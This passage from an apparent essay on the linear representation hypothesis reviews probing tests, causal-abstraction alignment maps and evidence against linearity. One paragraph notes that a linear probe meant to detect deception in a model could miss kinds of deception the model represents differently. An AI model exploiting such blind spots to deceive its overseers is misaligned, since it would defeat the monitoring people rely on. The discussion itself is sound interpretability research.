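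Reizinger and colleagues then trained linear decoders on two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, to predict properties that people had labelled, such as whether the object was unusually bright. After correcting for 85 comparisons, they found that accuracy for most properties was significantly above the 50% expected under the null hypothesis. But some properties, including brightness, could also be decoded from the raw pixels or from untrained networks, so accuracy above 50% doesn't show that training produced a linear representation. Failure to decode the properties would not have refuted the theory either, because they say the labelled properties are probably not the true variables behind the images.

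Lee and colleagues make two criticisms of such tests. They argue first that rejecting a null hypothesis doesn't establish the linear one, and that saying how activations would look without linear structure requires strong assumptions. This is right, as the example with 0, 1 and 3 illustrates. Second, they argue that the tests depend on assumptions about how the data arose, such as the von Mises–Fisher distribution. That applies to Reizinger and colleagues' theorem but not to their comparison with 50%, and shuffling requires few such assumptions.

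A more useful test would compare the probe's error with a tolerance ε instead of with chance. If a probe gets 20 of 1,000 new texts wrong, a 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 1.1% to 2.9%. This supports the claim that some linear probe meets ε = 5%, and it is evidence that this probe doesn't meet ε = 1%. To refute the claim that some linear probe meets ε = 1%, one also needs reason to think that no better linear probe exists. This is easier to establish when the error is squared error or cross-entropy, because training with enough data then finds nearly the best linear function.

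### Matching almost any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the hypothesis becomes empty if we avoid the trouble with the word "linear" by dropping it and looking for any representation that a model uses, whatever its shape.

They study causal abstraction, a way to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm, such as the country in a question about capitals, and looks for a part of the activation that plays the same role. An alignment map φ rewrites the activation in new coordinates, one group of which should hold the variable. Swapping that group between two inputs and applying the inverse of φ should then change the network's output exactly as changing the variable changes the algorithm's output. Distributed alignment search is the case in which φ is a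 rotation. Sutter and colleagues allow any invertible function, and make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

They prove that, under these conditions, every algorithm for the task has an alignment map that matches the network to it perfectly, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce.

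A lookup table shows why this is possible. Every input has its own activation, so φ can give each one a code consisting of a country and a label for everything else about the input. Combining "France" with the label from a question about Germany's capital gives a code that belongs to no real input. The inverse of φ can send that code to any unused activation that makes the model answer "Paris". This works even if the network doesn't store the country separately. A rotation can't be chosen this freely, because where it sends d linearly independent vectors determines where it sends every other vector.

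The experiments show that such maps can be learned even for networks that can't do the task. In one experiment, models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger of four Pythia language models had learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to randomly initialised models of every size. In the largest model, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most complex map worked almost perfectly throughout training. Linear maps improved as the model did and came close only by the end.

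The choice of map also affected where a variable appeared to be located. In a small network that judged whether two pairs of vectors were of the same kind (both equal or both unequal), linear maps worked much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, but nonlinear maps showed no such difference. For an algorithm that copies the first vector, all the maps stayed near 50% accuracy, although according to the theorem a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps.

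Requiring the maps to be linear gives the claim content, but so do other restrictions, such as requiring a map to work on new names. This rules out some uninformative matches, since the nonlinear maps failed when the training and test sentences contained different names. Sutter and colleagues feel that the linear maps' closer match to the model's progress favours linear representations, but say they can't justify this formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, which suggests that they too may partly learn the task.

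This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a method that searches only for linear subspaces assumes part of what it should test, while one that searches for any kind of representation will always find one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. Most of the searches used linear maps, which would miss such a variable, so this finding is weaker evidence for linearity than it would otherwise be.

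*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can give a wrong answer by combining causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible linear maps made such mistakes more likely, but simple rotations failed on tasks that needed more flexibility.

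### A research guide or a fact to rely on

In Anthropic's July 2024 update, Olah suggests that none of the current definitions may last, but that "imperfect theories and frames can still be productive". Olah recommends *Proofs and Refutations*, in which the philosopher Imre Lakatos describes mathematicians who improve their definitions as counterexamples appear. The history of the hypothesis gives this view some support. The search for directions led to sparse autoencoders, and circular representations of the days of the week prompted Olah to separate one-dimensionality from mathematical linearity. That change made the hypothesis easier to test, because a circle now counts against one-dimensionality but not against linearity.

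Hewitt objects to a different use of the hypothesis, in which researchers let linearity shape their intuitions about what an intervention will do. Networks may contain a surprising amount of linear structure, but Hewitt recommends judging methods for controlling and monitoring models by how well they work.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the consequences of wrongly assuming linearity depend on how the assumption is used. If a researcher exploring a model assumes linearity and misses a curved feature, someone else may find it later. If a company relies on a linear probe to detect deception, and the model represents some kinds of deception differently, the probe may miss deception it was meant to catch. Linear probes' success on other concepts is a reason to try one for deception, but only tests on varied examples of deception can justify relying on it.

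### Evidence against each sense

Once someone has fixed the model, layer, feature and data, an observation can count against each sense.

- Against the subspace sense: the offsets of new word pairs line up with the concept's direction no better than those of random pairs. Park and colleagues found this for things and their parts at the last layer of LLaMA-2.
- Against the decodability sense: with plenty of training data, the best linear function still misses the stated tolerance on new texts, as happened with black and white discs in Othello-GPT.
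- Against the additive sense: for two features on a list fixed in advance, h(both) − h(first only) − h(second only) + h(neither) is about as long as the change that either feature causes alone.
- Against the intervention sense: adding the vector, at a strength the model itself reaches on ordinary text, lowers the score for the target concept on many texts. Tan and colleagues observed such reversals, but at strengths they had chosen themselves.
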